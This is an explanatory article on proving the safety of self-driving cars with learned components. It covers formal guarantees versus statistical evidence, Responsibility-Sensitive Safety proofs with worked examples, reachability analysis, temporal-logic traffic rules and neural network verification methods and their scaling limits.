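# Can self-driving cars that rely on learned models be proved safe?

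## What does it mean to prove that a self-driving car is safe?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that software steers, brakes and navigates through traffic without a human driver. As of late 2026, such cars carry passengers in several American cities. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Tesla had more than 1,500 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in November, up from 42 in May, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

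Most of what these cars do is learned rather than programmed line by line. Engineers train neural networks, mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values, on recorded driving until the outputs are right often enough. Nobody has a full description of how such a network responds to every possible input, but companies still talk of proof. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an approach "where safety is proven, not just promised", and Waymo's standard for releasing a new version of the software is "the absence of unreasonable risk".

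People may call a self-driving car "proven" safe on the basis of either a formal guarantee or statistical evidence. A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification whenever stated assumptions hold. Statistical evidence is an estimate of how often a system fails, with its uncertainty, based on observed or simulated driving. Using the same word for both causes a good deal of confusion about self-driving cars.

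### From sensors to steering

A learned driving system is driving software that uses trained neural networks for some or all of perception, prediction and planning. Suppose a van has stopped in the lane ahead. Cameras record it, lidar measures its distance with laser pulses, and radar measures its speed, even through rain or fog. Perception turns these signals into a description of the scene, which here includes a stationary van 60 m ahead in the car's lane. Prediction estimates what other road users will do over the next few seconds, such as a cyclist behind the van swinging out around it. Planning chooses a path and a speed. Control converts the plan into a steering angle and brake pressure, and the cycle repeats with new sensor data.

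Control, the last step, is the best understood. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* quotes Luca Carlone of MIT, who points out that control relies on well-established technology but acts on perception results that nobody can guarantee are correct.

In a modular design, a separate component does each job. Waymo's early cars, for example, had one model to find pedestrians and another to tell when a light turned green. Engineers can test each component against a clear objective and usually work out which one failed. The weakness of this design is in how the components connect. In their survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that perception modules may optimise detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and that the planner works from a summary that omits some of the information the sensors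 collected.

An end-to-end model is one network, trained as a whole, that turns sensor data into a planned path or control commands. Training uses errors in the final path to adjust every layer, including the layers that process images. However, this design makes a failure harder to trace to a cause.

Companies developing self-driving cars disagree about which design is safer. In August 2026 Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that a purely end-to-end system does not meet the company's safety standard at Waymo's scale. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) contrasts Waymo with Tesla, Wayve and Waabi, which are building end-to-end systems, and adds that the standards Waymo wants everyone to adopt also favour the company with the longest head start. Waymo's accompanying blog post, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully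 Autonomous Miles* (2026), gives no test results for the end-to-end systems Waymo says it tried, so outsiders cannot check Thirumalai's claim.

The dispute is partly about what "end-to-end" means. Waymo criticizes networks that go straight from raw pixels to steering commands, which Guan and colleagues call the narrowest sense of the term. Most of the recent systems called end-to-end keep some internal structure, such as a bird's-eye map of occupied space or a list of objects. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that the model in Waymo's own commercial fleet is trained end to end, like Tesla's and Wayve's.

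Waymo's cars have a mixed design. One component fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. A vision-language model (VLM) runs alongside it and is meant for unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is technically clear. A VLM is a general model trained on images and text that answers in text. Waymo trained this one using Google's Gemini, then trained it further on driving data. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate a path, and a separate layer checks that path before the car follows it. NVIDIA describes a similar split in the software for the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, where an end-to-end stack drives and a classical safety stack runs in parallel.

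Whether a driving system can be proved safe depends less on its label than on what its network outputs. If the network outputs only a steering angle, there is little to check before the car moves. But if it outputs a planned path, a runtime guard can compare that path with the map and the known obstacles. A runtime guard is a separate component that checks each planned action and blocks or replaces those that break a rule. A guard alone doesn't prove the car safe, though. Waymo calls its own checking layer "AI-based", so part of that layer may also need checking.

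### The parts of a formal guarantee

Formal verification, which means proving properties of software and machines, has worked well in other areas. In *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020) list operating system kernels, cryptographic protocols and control software for drones among its successes.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, lay out the procedure. The engineer supplies a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to verify. The verifier answers yes or no, and a "no" normally comes with a counterexample, a run of events in which the property fails. A formal guarantee about a car therefore has four parts:

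- a specification, the precise statement of what the car must or must not do;
- a model of the car and the world around it;
- assumptions, which say when the model can stand in for the real thing;
- a proof that the specification follows.

The third part does more work than its place in the list suggests. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, separate an abstract guarantee, which is about a model, from an operational guarantee, which is about a real machine in a real place. They connect the two like this:

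(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

Here m is the model, x is the data and other material it is based on, w is the real car, e is the car's surroundings, u is all four together, and ⊨ means "satisfies". If the model satisfies the abstract guarantee Ĝ, and the assumptions A hold for this pairing of model and reality, then the real car satisfies G. Without A, the proof shows only that the model satisfies Ĝ.

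Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers, published from 2014 to 2024, on cyber-physical systems, which are machines in which software controls something physical. Of the labels they attached to these assumptions, 53.8% concerned modelling and only 8.5% sensing and perception. Assumptions specific to neural networks were rare. The percentages are rough, because the sample covers much more than cars and some papers include perception in a broader modelling assumption. Still, the literature seems to cover perception and neural networks least, although these are the parts of a learned driving system most open to doubt.

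Seshia and colleagues ask how to specify a module that tells humans from other objects, when nobody can define a human in terms of pixels. They specify the behavior of the whole car instead, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from every object while moving, which doesn't require mentioning the network. The car's surroundings are harder to model. In rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, and if a model of the traffic allows other drivers to do anything, the verifier reports many failures that would never happen.

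### One braking system, two kinds of claim

A claim about an automatic braking system might be that it always stops the car before a stationary obstacle detected 60 m away, if the car is travelling below 20 m/s (72 km/h) and the brakes slow it at 5 m/s².

That is a theorem with a short proof. A car that slows at a constant rate a from speed v travels v²/(2a) before it stops. At 20 m/s, with a = 5 m/s², this distance is 40 m, and at lower speeds it is shorter, so the car always has at least 20 m to spare. The proof covers every speed up to the limit, which no finite number of test runs could do.

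The calculation ignores reaction time. With a delay of r seconds before braking, the stopping distance becomes vr + v²/(2a), and a one-second delay uses up the 20 m margin. Even without a delay, the car cannot stop in time if it brakes at less than about 3.3 m/s². At 3 m/s², perhaps on a slippery road, it hits the obstacle at roughly 6 m/s. *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (2017) analyses emergency braking in a line of three cars and finds the same dependence on separation, speed, braking profile and reaction time, though real braking profiles are often complex or unknown.

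Researchers have proved much harder things than this. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) presents proofs in which the top speed of obstacles and the size of sensor errors are symbols for the user to fill in. A theorem prover did 85% of the proof steps automatically. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas that Mobileye researchers published in 2017, gives safe distances for moving traffic, much as v²/(2a) gives the stopping distance here.

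A different claim about the same brakes is that they failed in 2 of 10,000 trials. This is statistical evidence, which has a sample and a failure count, and should also have a bound on the true failure rate at a stated confidence level. Here the observed rate is 0.02%, and the true rate is below about 0.063% with 95% confidence. If the true rate were any higher, 10,000 trials would produce two or fewer failures less than 5% of the time.

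The tester doesn't need an equation for the brakes or an understanding of the network, but the bound does assume that the trials are independent of one another and that they resemble the driving that comes afterwards. Li and colleagues use the second assumption, "no distribution shift", as a worked example of one that a tester can check and find false.

Different things would refute the theorem and the estimate. A mistake in the algebra would refute the theorem, but a car sliding into a van on ice would not, because its brakes never delivered the 5 m/s² that the theorem assumes. If a car met every condition and still hit the van, the algebra would still be correct, but the operational guarantee would be false, because real cars would not slow down as the model assumes. The estimate already allows for failures, so one more crash would hardly weaken it. A second batch of 10,000 trials with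 40 failures would undermine it, and so would the discovery that the testers ran trials only on dry days.

Each also leaves out something a passenger would want to know. The theorem assumes that the obstacle has been "seen at 60 m", and doesn't cover how often a camera and a network will miss a grey van under a grey sky. The estimate includes such misses but doesn't show what they have in common. If both failures involved an overturned lorry, and the sample held only two overturned lorries, then 0.02% is a very poor estimate of how likely the car is to fail when it meets a third. Crash counts from real roads are also incomplete. Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026), an opinion piece, observes that these counts leave out incidents in which cars block emergency responders or pass stopped school buses.

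For a realistic network, one generally cannot prove the "seen at 60 m" part. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) calls a formal check of the sensor and network infeasible, because the network is too complex and no one can model the sensor and its random surroundings well enough. It instead proposes working out what the rest of the car needs from the network, then monitoring whether the network meets those needs while the car is driving.

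Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois combines the two kinds of evidence using what it calls a perception contract. In the braking example, suppose the distance estimate is never wrong by more than 5 m. A car that brakes as soon as the reading falls to 65 m then has at least 60 m of road left, so the theorem applies. That step is proved, but the claim that the network stays within 5 m is statistical, so the case for the whole system's safety can be no stronger than the evidence for that claim.

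### Where the car drives, and how developers test it

All of this holds only within the car's operating domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers designed it to drive itself. Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021) stress in *Safety in Autonomous Driving* that verification can guarantee safety only inside that domain, so the car also needs a way to detect that it is about to leave and a safe fallback for when it does.

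In practice, the limits of the domain change. Texas Public Radio reports that Waymo and Tesla have concentrated on the sunbelt, where the weather is mild, and that Waymo recalled vehicles in May 2026 after floodwater washed one of them off a San Antonio road. Hatlestad (2026), a climate campaigner, writes in the opinion piece *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* that Waymo left freeways nationwide, also in May, because its cars kept entering closed construction zones, and that California's motor vehicle department barred it from the state's freeways in November. If that account is right, "freeways" was too broad a description of where the cars could cope.

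Testing inside the domain can be open-loop or closed-loop, and the results mean different things. An open-loop test gives the model sensor recordings from a past trip and measures how far its proposed path lies from the one the original driver took. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions change what happens next. Suppose a model steers 20 cm too far left at every step. The error stays at 20 cm in an open-loop test, because each new frame was recorded from the original driver's position, but in a closed-loop test the errors add up. After ten steps the car is two metres too far left, in a position that may be rare in the model's training data.

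Guan and colleagues add that open-loop scores penalise safe paths that differ from the recorded one, and that a model can score well by relying on data about the car's own motion and making little use of the cameras. In a halfway form of testing, the car moves freely through recorded traffic that does not respond to it. Waymo counts this as open-loop too, and compares it to stepping into a video replay.

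Closed-loop tests mostly run in simulation, and a failure rate measured there applies to the road only to the extent that the simulated traffic and sensor data resemble real ones. When Fremont and colleagues repeated simulated tests on a track, the car behaved broadly as it had in simulation, but its paths differed significantly. Developers therefore need a score to judge whether a simulation is close enough to reality. Benchmarks such as the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC) try to provide one.

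Three questions remain. What can anyone prove about a car that perceives the road through a neural network, and under which assumptions? Where there is no proof, what do developers and regulators use instead, and how far can we rely on it? And what changes when a company takes a general model, trained on all kinds of images and text, and fine-tunes it to drive?

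## What do proofs about driving rules show, and what do they assume?

The theorem about braking for a stationary obstacle involves only one moving car. In traffic, whether a car can stop in time also depends on what other drivers do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents an influential attempt to deal with this, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with vehicles on every side, can do nothing to stop one of them from swerving into it, and it could avoid all such situations only by staying out of traffic. Since nobody can prove that a self-driving car will never be in a crash, the paper tries to prove instead that it will never cause one.

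RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics. Drivers should not hit someone from behind, not cut in recklessly, treat right of way as something others give them rather than something they take, be careful where they can't see far, and avoid an accident if they can do so without causing another. The first rule is the simplest, and it shows how the method works.

### The safe following distance

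Two cars drive along a single lane, the rear one at speed v_r and the front one at v_f. The worst case is that the front car suddenly brakes hard while the rear car is still speeding up. The rear car then takes a moment to react, and brakes less hard than the front car. Four numbers describe this:

- ρ, the rear car's response time;
- a, the most it will accelerate during that time;
- b_min, the least braking it will apply afterwards;
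- b_max, the hardest the front car will brake.

During the response time the rear car travels at most v_r·ρ + ½aρ², and its speed rises to at most v_r + aρ. It then brakes at b_min and needs another (v_r + aρ)²/(2·b_min) to stop, by the same formula as for the stationary obstacle. The front car stops after v_f²/(2·b_max). The cars stay apart if the gap between them at the start is larger than the rear car's total distance minus the front car's. The smallest safe gap is therefore

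d = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max))

The "max" is there because the sum comes out negative when the front car is much faster, and a gap can't be negative.

This compares only the cars' final positions, and they might touch earlier. The proof rules that out by assuming that b_min is smaller than b_max. Once the cars are at the same speed, the front car slows down faster, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

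That condition appears in the proof but not in the statement of the result. Suppose the rear car reacts instantly and brakes at 10 m/s² from 20 m/s, while the front car brakes at only 5 m/s² from 15 m/s. The formula gives a safe distance of zero, but the gap shrinks by 2.5 m in the first second. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a higher b_min for robotic cars because they can brake more effectively than a typical human driver. Anyone who raises b_min needs to check that it is still below b_max.

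If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the rear car travels 10.25 m while it reacts, reaches 21 m/s, and needs another 55.1 m to stop. The front car needs 25 m to stop, so the safe distance is about 40.4 m, or roughly a two-second gap.

Suppose the rear car keeps exactly that distance, but the road is wet and it can brake at only 3 m/s². Its braking distance is now 73.5 m, so the safe distance would have been about 58.8 m. The gap is 18.4 m too short, and the rear car hits the front car, which has already stopped, at 10.5 m/s (38 km/h). As with the stationary obstacle, the proof is still valid, but its assumption about the brakes was false.

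The other numbers matter too:

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Rear car brakes at only 3 m/s² | 58.8 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| Response time of 1 s | 56.5 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Front car stops dead | 65.4 m |

A larger b_max makes the assumption about the front car safer, but makes the rear car follow at a greater distance. If b_max is infinite, the rear car has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and traffic doesn't flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should choose these values, because choosing them means deciding what one driver may expect of another. That seems right, but it also means that someone can make the guarantee look stronger or weaker by changing the values, without changing the car.

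### From a safe gap to no collision

The formula describes a single moment. To cover a whole trip, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a situation "dangerous" when the gap is smaller than d and define a proper response to it. For the first ρ seconds, the rear car may do anything except accelerate harder than a. After that, it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped and the gap is still too small, it must not move off.

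The proof is by induction. It shows that the car starts out safe, and that from any safe moment it gets to the next one without hitting the car in front.

1. The car moves off only when the gap is safe.
2. While the gap stays safe there can be no collision, because the gap has to fall below d before it can reach zero.
3. At the moment the gap falls below d, the car still has just enough room to use up its response time, brake and stop. That is how the formula defines d.
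4. The car keeps up the proper response until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped, it waits for a safe gap. Either way it is back at a safe moment, and the argument repeats.

However long the trip, there is no point at which the car can hit the one in front.

On a wider road, another car can cut in and immediately reduce the gap to less than d. RSS therefore also defines a safe sideways distance. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. A car has to brake if it catches up with another in its own lane, and stop drifting if it drifts in from the next lane.

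When several cars are nearby, RSS calculates separately the limit each one places on the self-driving car's acceleration, then applies the strictest. This works only because the definitions never produce contradictory limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a rule that sounds reasonable but would create a contradiction, which is that a driver should speed up a little when someone approaches fast from behind. A driver with one car braking ahead and another approaching fast from behind would then have to brake and accelerate at the same time.

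Other researchers have since checked parts of this more formally. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises RSS in dL, a logic for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, and verifies that the resulting model is safe. The model's controller can drive freely while the gap is safe and must otherwise carry out an evasion manoeuvre. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) reduces each RSS rule to a condition and a response that is safe to carry out whenever the condition holds.

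Such a pair does not depend on how the car chooses its actions while the gap is safe. The driver could be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as a mechanism such as a runtime guard starts the proper response in time. This is why RSS interests people who build learned driving systems.

### What "cause" means here

The word "cause" has a narrow meaning in RSS. The model is an interpretation of the duty of care, the principle in tort law that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A road user is responsible for a collision if it failed to make the proper response. By this definition, a car that always makes the proper response is never responsible for a collision, but that doesn't show that anyone is safer.

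Theorems do support the definition, though. The one about following assumes very little about the front driver, who can even be drunk or asleep. If the rear car responds properly, it will not hit the front car, provided that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max.

The theorem about traffic in general needs a much stronger assumption, that all road users make the proper response. If they do, there are no collisions, a result that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia". *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) also says that the constraints must hold for every traffic participant, not just the car being proved safe. The guarantee doesn't cover a self-driving car that shares the road with human drivers, because people tailgate and run red lights.

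Under RSS, a car must try to avoid a crash that would be another driver's fault, if it can do so without breaking its own obligations to everyone else. The car plans its escape as if the other driver will keep accelerating or braking at the same rate. If the other driver does something different, the escape may fail, so RSS doesn't guarantee that the car will avoid crashes in which other people break the rules.

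*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) rewrites the RSS rules in deontic logic, a logic of obligation and permission. It treats the line between assertive and aggressive driving as dependent on what a particular society accepts. A proof can show what follows from drawing the line in a given place, but not where to draw it.

### Pedestrians and hidden objects

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat pedestrians much like cars, with different numbers. Someone standing on a residential street might walk off in any direction. With a response time of half a second, and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², that person could cover 50 cm before stopping, so an approaching car must always be able to react, brake and stay outside a circle of that radius. They note that Usain Bolt's acceleration has been estimated at about 3.1 m/s². They give a danger zone of about 15 m for someone running at 10 km/h. The stopping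 formula gives only about 5 m with the same settings, so the larger figure presumably includes something they don't explain.

The car's duties depend largely on who has priority. If a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing and her light is red, an approaching car may drive at normal speed on the assumption that she will stay on the pavement. If she steps out while the car still has room to stop, it must stop. If she steps out too late for the car to stop and it hits her, the car is not responsible.

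Hidden objects are harder to handle because a car can't respond to something its sensors can't detect. RSS requires the car to allow for a road user in every hidden spot, moving at any speed within a range fixed for that place. It excludes speeds outside that range, and situations that could arise only if somebody had already broken the rules, as "unreasonable".

Without exceptions to the RSS rules, nobody could drive normally. At 30 m/s, a car that brakes at 10 m/s² needs 45 m to stop. To be safe from a stationary car hidden by the vehicle in front, it would always have to stay at least 45 m back, and motorway drivers often follow much more closely. RSS therefore lets the following car assume that the vehicle in front will not swerve around a stationary car at the last moment. If it does, the following car may hit the stationary one. Neither of those cars is responsible under RSS, and the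 driver who swerved broke the rules but was not in the crash.

One of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' examples is a child hidden behind a parked car. They assume a limit on how fast a hidden person can move sideways, and if the limit is low, the car doesn't have to allow for the child running out in front of it. A regulator could set the limit high enough near schools that cars would have to crawl past parked vehicles. Even then, the proof would show only that the car will avoid a child who moves no faster than the limit.

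### Computing where everyone could be

The formulas in RSS come from working out a worst case by hand. In reachability analysis, a computer calculates every state (combination of position and speed) that a road user could be in at each future moment. *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) calls it the most popular way to verify self-driving cars.

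If a car is travelling at 20 m/s and its driver may brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 2 m/s², it will be between 16 and 21 m further on after one second, between 24 and 44 m after two, and between 25 and 69 m after three. The self-driving car's planner compares these ranges with its own car's planned position at each moment. If they never overlap, the other driver cannot cause a collision during the three seconds while staying within those limits. Exact ranges are usually too hard to compute, so the software errs on the side of caution by making them slightly too large.

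A fully self-driving car has to do this while driving, because nobody can list every traffic situation beforehand. Mehdipour and colleagues describe an early version that worked only if all vehicles communicated with each other and kept a constant speed. Later researchers removed those restrictions and ran the method on a real vehicle. A tool called SPOT now computes the ranges for other road users on any road network. Theorem provers, by contrast, can cover an unlimited number of road users at once, but most need human help, so they usually can't check plans while the car is driving.

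The range of positions another car could reach grows quickly. In the example, the other car could be anywhere in a 44 m stretch of road after three seconds, and if its driver might also steer, it could be in the next lane too. A self-driving car that avoided every place others could physically reach would hardly move, so researchers often consider only legal behaviour, sometimes adding illegal behaviour that a driver could reasonably foresee. RSS involves the same trade-off, since a lower b_max gives smoother traffic but a weaker guarantee.

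Most of these systems also keep a fail-safe manoeuvre ready, such as braking to a stop in a safe place. If the software can't find a new safe plan in time, the car carries out that manoeuvre.

### Writing traffic law in logic

Traffic law covers a good deal more than collisions. To state it precisely, researchers use temporal logic, a notation for claims about what happens when. Mehdipour and colleagues give this example:

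G(por → (sd U pos))

Here por means "a pedestrian is on the road", sd means "the car slows down", and pos means "the pedestrian is on the sidewalk". G stands for "always" and U for "until". In English, whenever a pedestrian is on the road, the car slows down until she reaches the sidewalk.

Read literally, this rule has two faults. A car that has already stopped for the pedestrian is no longer slowing down, so it breaks the rule by waiting for her. And "until", in its standard reading, requires that she eventually reach the sidewalk, so if she falls and stays on the road, the car breaks the rule whatever it does. Both faults are easy to repair. Letting sd include standing still, for instance, fixes the first. But this is one short rule written as an illustration, and a traffic code has hundreds of rules that could contain similar faults.

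Some versions of the logic also measure by how much a car keeps or breaks a rule. A speed limit becomes G[0,T](v(t) < v_max), which means the speed stays below the limit from time 0 to time T. If the limit is 14 m/s and the car's highest speed during that time is 13 m/s, the car keeps the rule by a margin of 1 m/s. Engineers can use that margin to compare plans or to train a network.

Researchers have formalised parts of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and of German traffic law in this way, including rules for motorways and overtaking. Real rules also conflict, as when a car has to leave its lane to keep clear of a pedestrian. Some researchers therefore rank the rules and accept a path unless another would have broken only less important rules. Mehdipour and colleagues point out that no one knows how to apply such a ranking when it is uncertain whether an object is a pedestrian or a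 parked vehicle.

Most of this work stops short of proof. A monitor can check whether one drive satisfied a formula, but verification has to cover every possible drive. All the verification papers in Mehdipour and colleagues' review deal with conditions of the form "this bad thing never happens", and the review describes methods for more complicated rules as being in their infancy.

In a learned driving system, the value of por comes from a neural network. One group of researchers has written formulas about the network's outputs themselves. For example, one formula requires that if the network labels an object a cyclist with probability above 0.7, it still does so with probability above 0.6 in the next five frames. This would catch a network whose labels keep changing. But a network that mistakes the cyclist for a signpost in every frame would pass, because the formula's condition is never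 met.

### The dispute over what RSS proves

In 2024 David Manheim used RSS to answer critics who say that formal proof is useless for systems that have to deal with the physical world. His post on the forum LessWrong, *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, proposes building a guarantee in layers, from verified low-level code, through sensors with known failure rates, to RSS as the definition of safe driving. He argued that a narrow guarantee is possible for cars, though it would not solve AI safety in general. He wrote that if other cars follow the law, cars that obey RSS "will only have accidents if their sensors are incorrect".

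A commenter whom Manheim calls Oliver called this a total misrepresentation. He said that a car might misjudge its braking distance on a slippery road, that its software might misread the road layout even though the sensors work, or that an obstruction might force cars off the road for a few metres. He also said that RSS doesn't mention pedestrians. When Manheim pointed him to the original paper, he accepted that it covers them, but thought it did so only cursorily, by assuming that they follow the rules too. He agreed that the paper contains valid proofs, but said that they are about a very simplified world and that getting from there to real roads is the hard part.

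Manheim then changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump into the road away from a crossing, for other illegal acts, and for events such as lightning strikes. He considers a driver safe if its own behaviour doesn't cause harm, and he thinks no driver can promise more than that.

Oliver was right about the original sentence, and the corrected version is better but still too strong. In the worked example above, the rear car crashes on a wet road even if its sensors are perfect and the front driver obeys every law. By RSS's standard, the rear car is also to blame, because it didn't brake at b_min. Manheim replied that slippery roads belong with ordinary engineering analysis and failure rates. That is reasonable, but the guarantee is then no more reliable than those rates.

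RSS covers pedestrians, but partly by assuming that hidden ones won't run into the road. Oliver's complaint about pedestrians was wrong as he first put it, but it has some merit.

The proofs show that a car will not hit the one in front if it has an accurate picture of the scene, it can brake as hard as the rule requires, and the car in front stays within its limits. They also show that nobody collides if everyone on the road follows the rules. These conditional guarantees are much weaker than what most people would understand by "provably safe", but they are useful because they replace an open-ended question about what might happen in traffic with a few quantities that engineers can measure, such as braking power and response time. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) makes a similar point, that RSS is less about how to drive safely than about breaking safety down into conditions that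 someone can check.

The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" is mathematicians' term for "apart from". Manheim added "modulo assumptions" to his title. Dietterich also proposed measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. By that measure, RSS has made good progress on the car in front, because the following car needs to know only a limit on how hard that car will brake and no longer has to predict when. RSS has not shrunk the assumptions that the tyres will grip and that the neural network has detected the car in front. Manheim hoped to handle perception much as engineers handle hardware, with a known failure rate, but Dietterich doubted that anyone could guarantee such a rate for objects unlike those in the network's training data.

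## Can the neural network itself be verified?

Proofs about driving rules take the network's output as given, while neural network verification tries to prove something about the network itself. An engineer specifies a set of inputs and which outputs are safe, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that no input in the set leads to an unsafe output. For example, the inputs might be every version of one photograph of a stop sign with no pixel more than 1% brighter or darker than in the original, and the only safe output might be the label "stop sign".

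A neural network can be verified in principle because, once trained, it is a long piece of arithmetic. Even if nobody understands why it works, anyone with the trained values can calculate what it does, both for a single input and for a range of inputs.

### Working out the bounds by hand

Most of that arithmetic is multiplication and addition. Between these steps come simple non-linear ones, often rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Here is a network with two inputs and two ReLU units, where x₁ and x₂ are the brightness of two pixels:

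h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose each pixel can range from 0.4 to 0.6, and the specification is that the output y stays below 0.3. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, goes through the network step by step and keeps only the lowest and highest possible values of each quantity.

1. The difference x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and at most 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The same goes for x₂ − x₁.
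2. The ReLUs turn negative values into zero, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 0.2.
3. Their sum y therefore lies between 0 and 0.4.

Since 0.4 is above the limit, the interval method doesn't prove the specification. The specification is still true, because the output is the difference in brightness between the two pixels, which can't exceed 0.2. The method gets 0.4 by adding the maximums of h₁ and h₂, even though one is always zero when the other is positive. Its bounds can be too wide but never too narrow, so any specification it proves is true, but it can fail to prove a true one.

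The error grows with depth. Suppose a second layer computes g₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂) and g₂ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂), and the new output is g₁ − g₂. The intervals are 0 to 0.4 for g₁ and 0 to 0.2 for g₂, which gives −0.2 to 0.4 for the output. The true range is still 0 to 0.2. The calculated range was twice as wide as the true one after one layer, and it is three times as wide after two. In a network with dozens of layers, it can become too wide to prove anything.

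Better methods keep a formula for each unit instead of two numbers. If the input z of a ReLU lies between −0.2 and 0.2, its output is never above the straight line z/2 + 0.1. So h₁ is at most (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 0.1, and h₂ is at most (x₂ − x₁)/2 + 0.1. Adding these cancels the pixels and leaves y ≤ 0.2, which proves the specification. CROWN, a widely used method, works this way. Its lines only approximate each ReLU, so its bounds still loosen with depth. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied CROWN to steering networks and found that adding depth without adding neurons made the bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times wider.

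### Exact methods

Given enough time, an exact method always either proves the specification or shows that it is false. When one such method, branch and bound, can't settle a problem, it splits the problem into smaller ones. In the two-pixel network, it could first consider only the cases where x₁ is at least as bright as x₂. Then h₂ is zero and h₁ is at most 0.2, so y is at most 0.2. The same bound holds in the other half by the same reasoning, so even crude intervals are now enough to prove the specification. In a larger network, the verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every piece or found a counterexample.

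Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combine logic with arithmetic, search for a counterexample, meaning an allowed input that produces an unsafe output. They treat each ReLU as a switch that is either on or off and look for a combination of settings that permits such an input. When some settings contradict each other, the solver rules out every combination that contains them. If it rules out all combinations, no counterexample exists.

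Two ReLUs have four combinations of on and off settings, and 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid checking most of these because the bounds often show that a unit is always on or always off. But no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, describes formal verification as "NP-complete and slow". They are part of the team behind α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the field's main competition every year from 2021 to 2025. "NP-complete" means that a method that was fast on every network could be adapted to quickly solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

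### How large a network can verifiers handle?

That competition is the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which has run every year since 2020. Its seventh edition took place in Lisbon in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's goal as objectively comparing how well verification methods scale and how fast they are.

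The sizes of the networks in the 2025 edition range from about 100 parameters (trained values) to 138 million. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list 25 sets of problems, including these:

| Network's task | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Advising aircraft how to avoid a collision | 13,000 | 5 |
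| Classifying small images with a vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 |
| Classifying small images into 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Generating an image of a vehicle and estimating its distance | 0.5–68 million | 5 |
| Classifying photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 150,000 |

These are the sizes of the networks that organisers set as problems, and a tool may have failed on any of them. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the problems for the largest network, VGGNet-16, allow only one pixel to change, and the image generator has up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs.

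Companies rarely publish the sizes of the models in their cars. The general vision-language models that some of them start from usually have billions of parameters, and even a small one with a billion would be seven times as large as VGGNet-16. The gap is much wider for transformers, the type of network on which these general models are built. A billion-parameter model is more than 10,000 times as large as the competition's vision transformers, which their designers cut down to two or three layers to make them easier to verify. These small transformers classify only about 60% of test images correctly.

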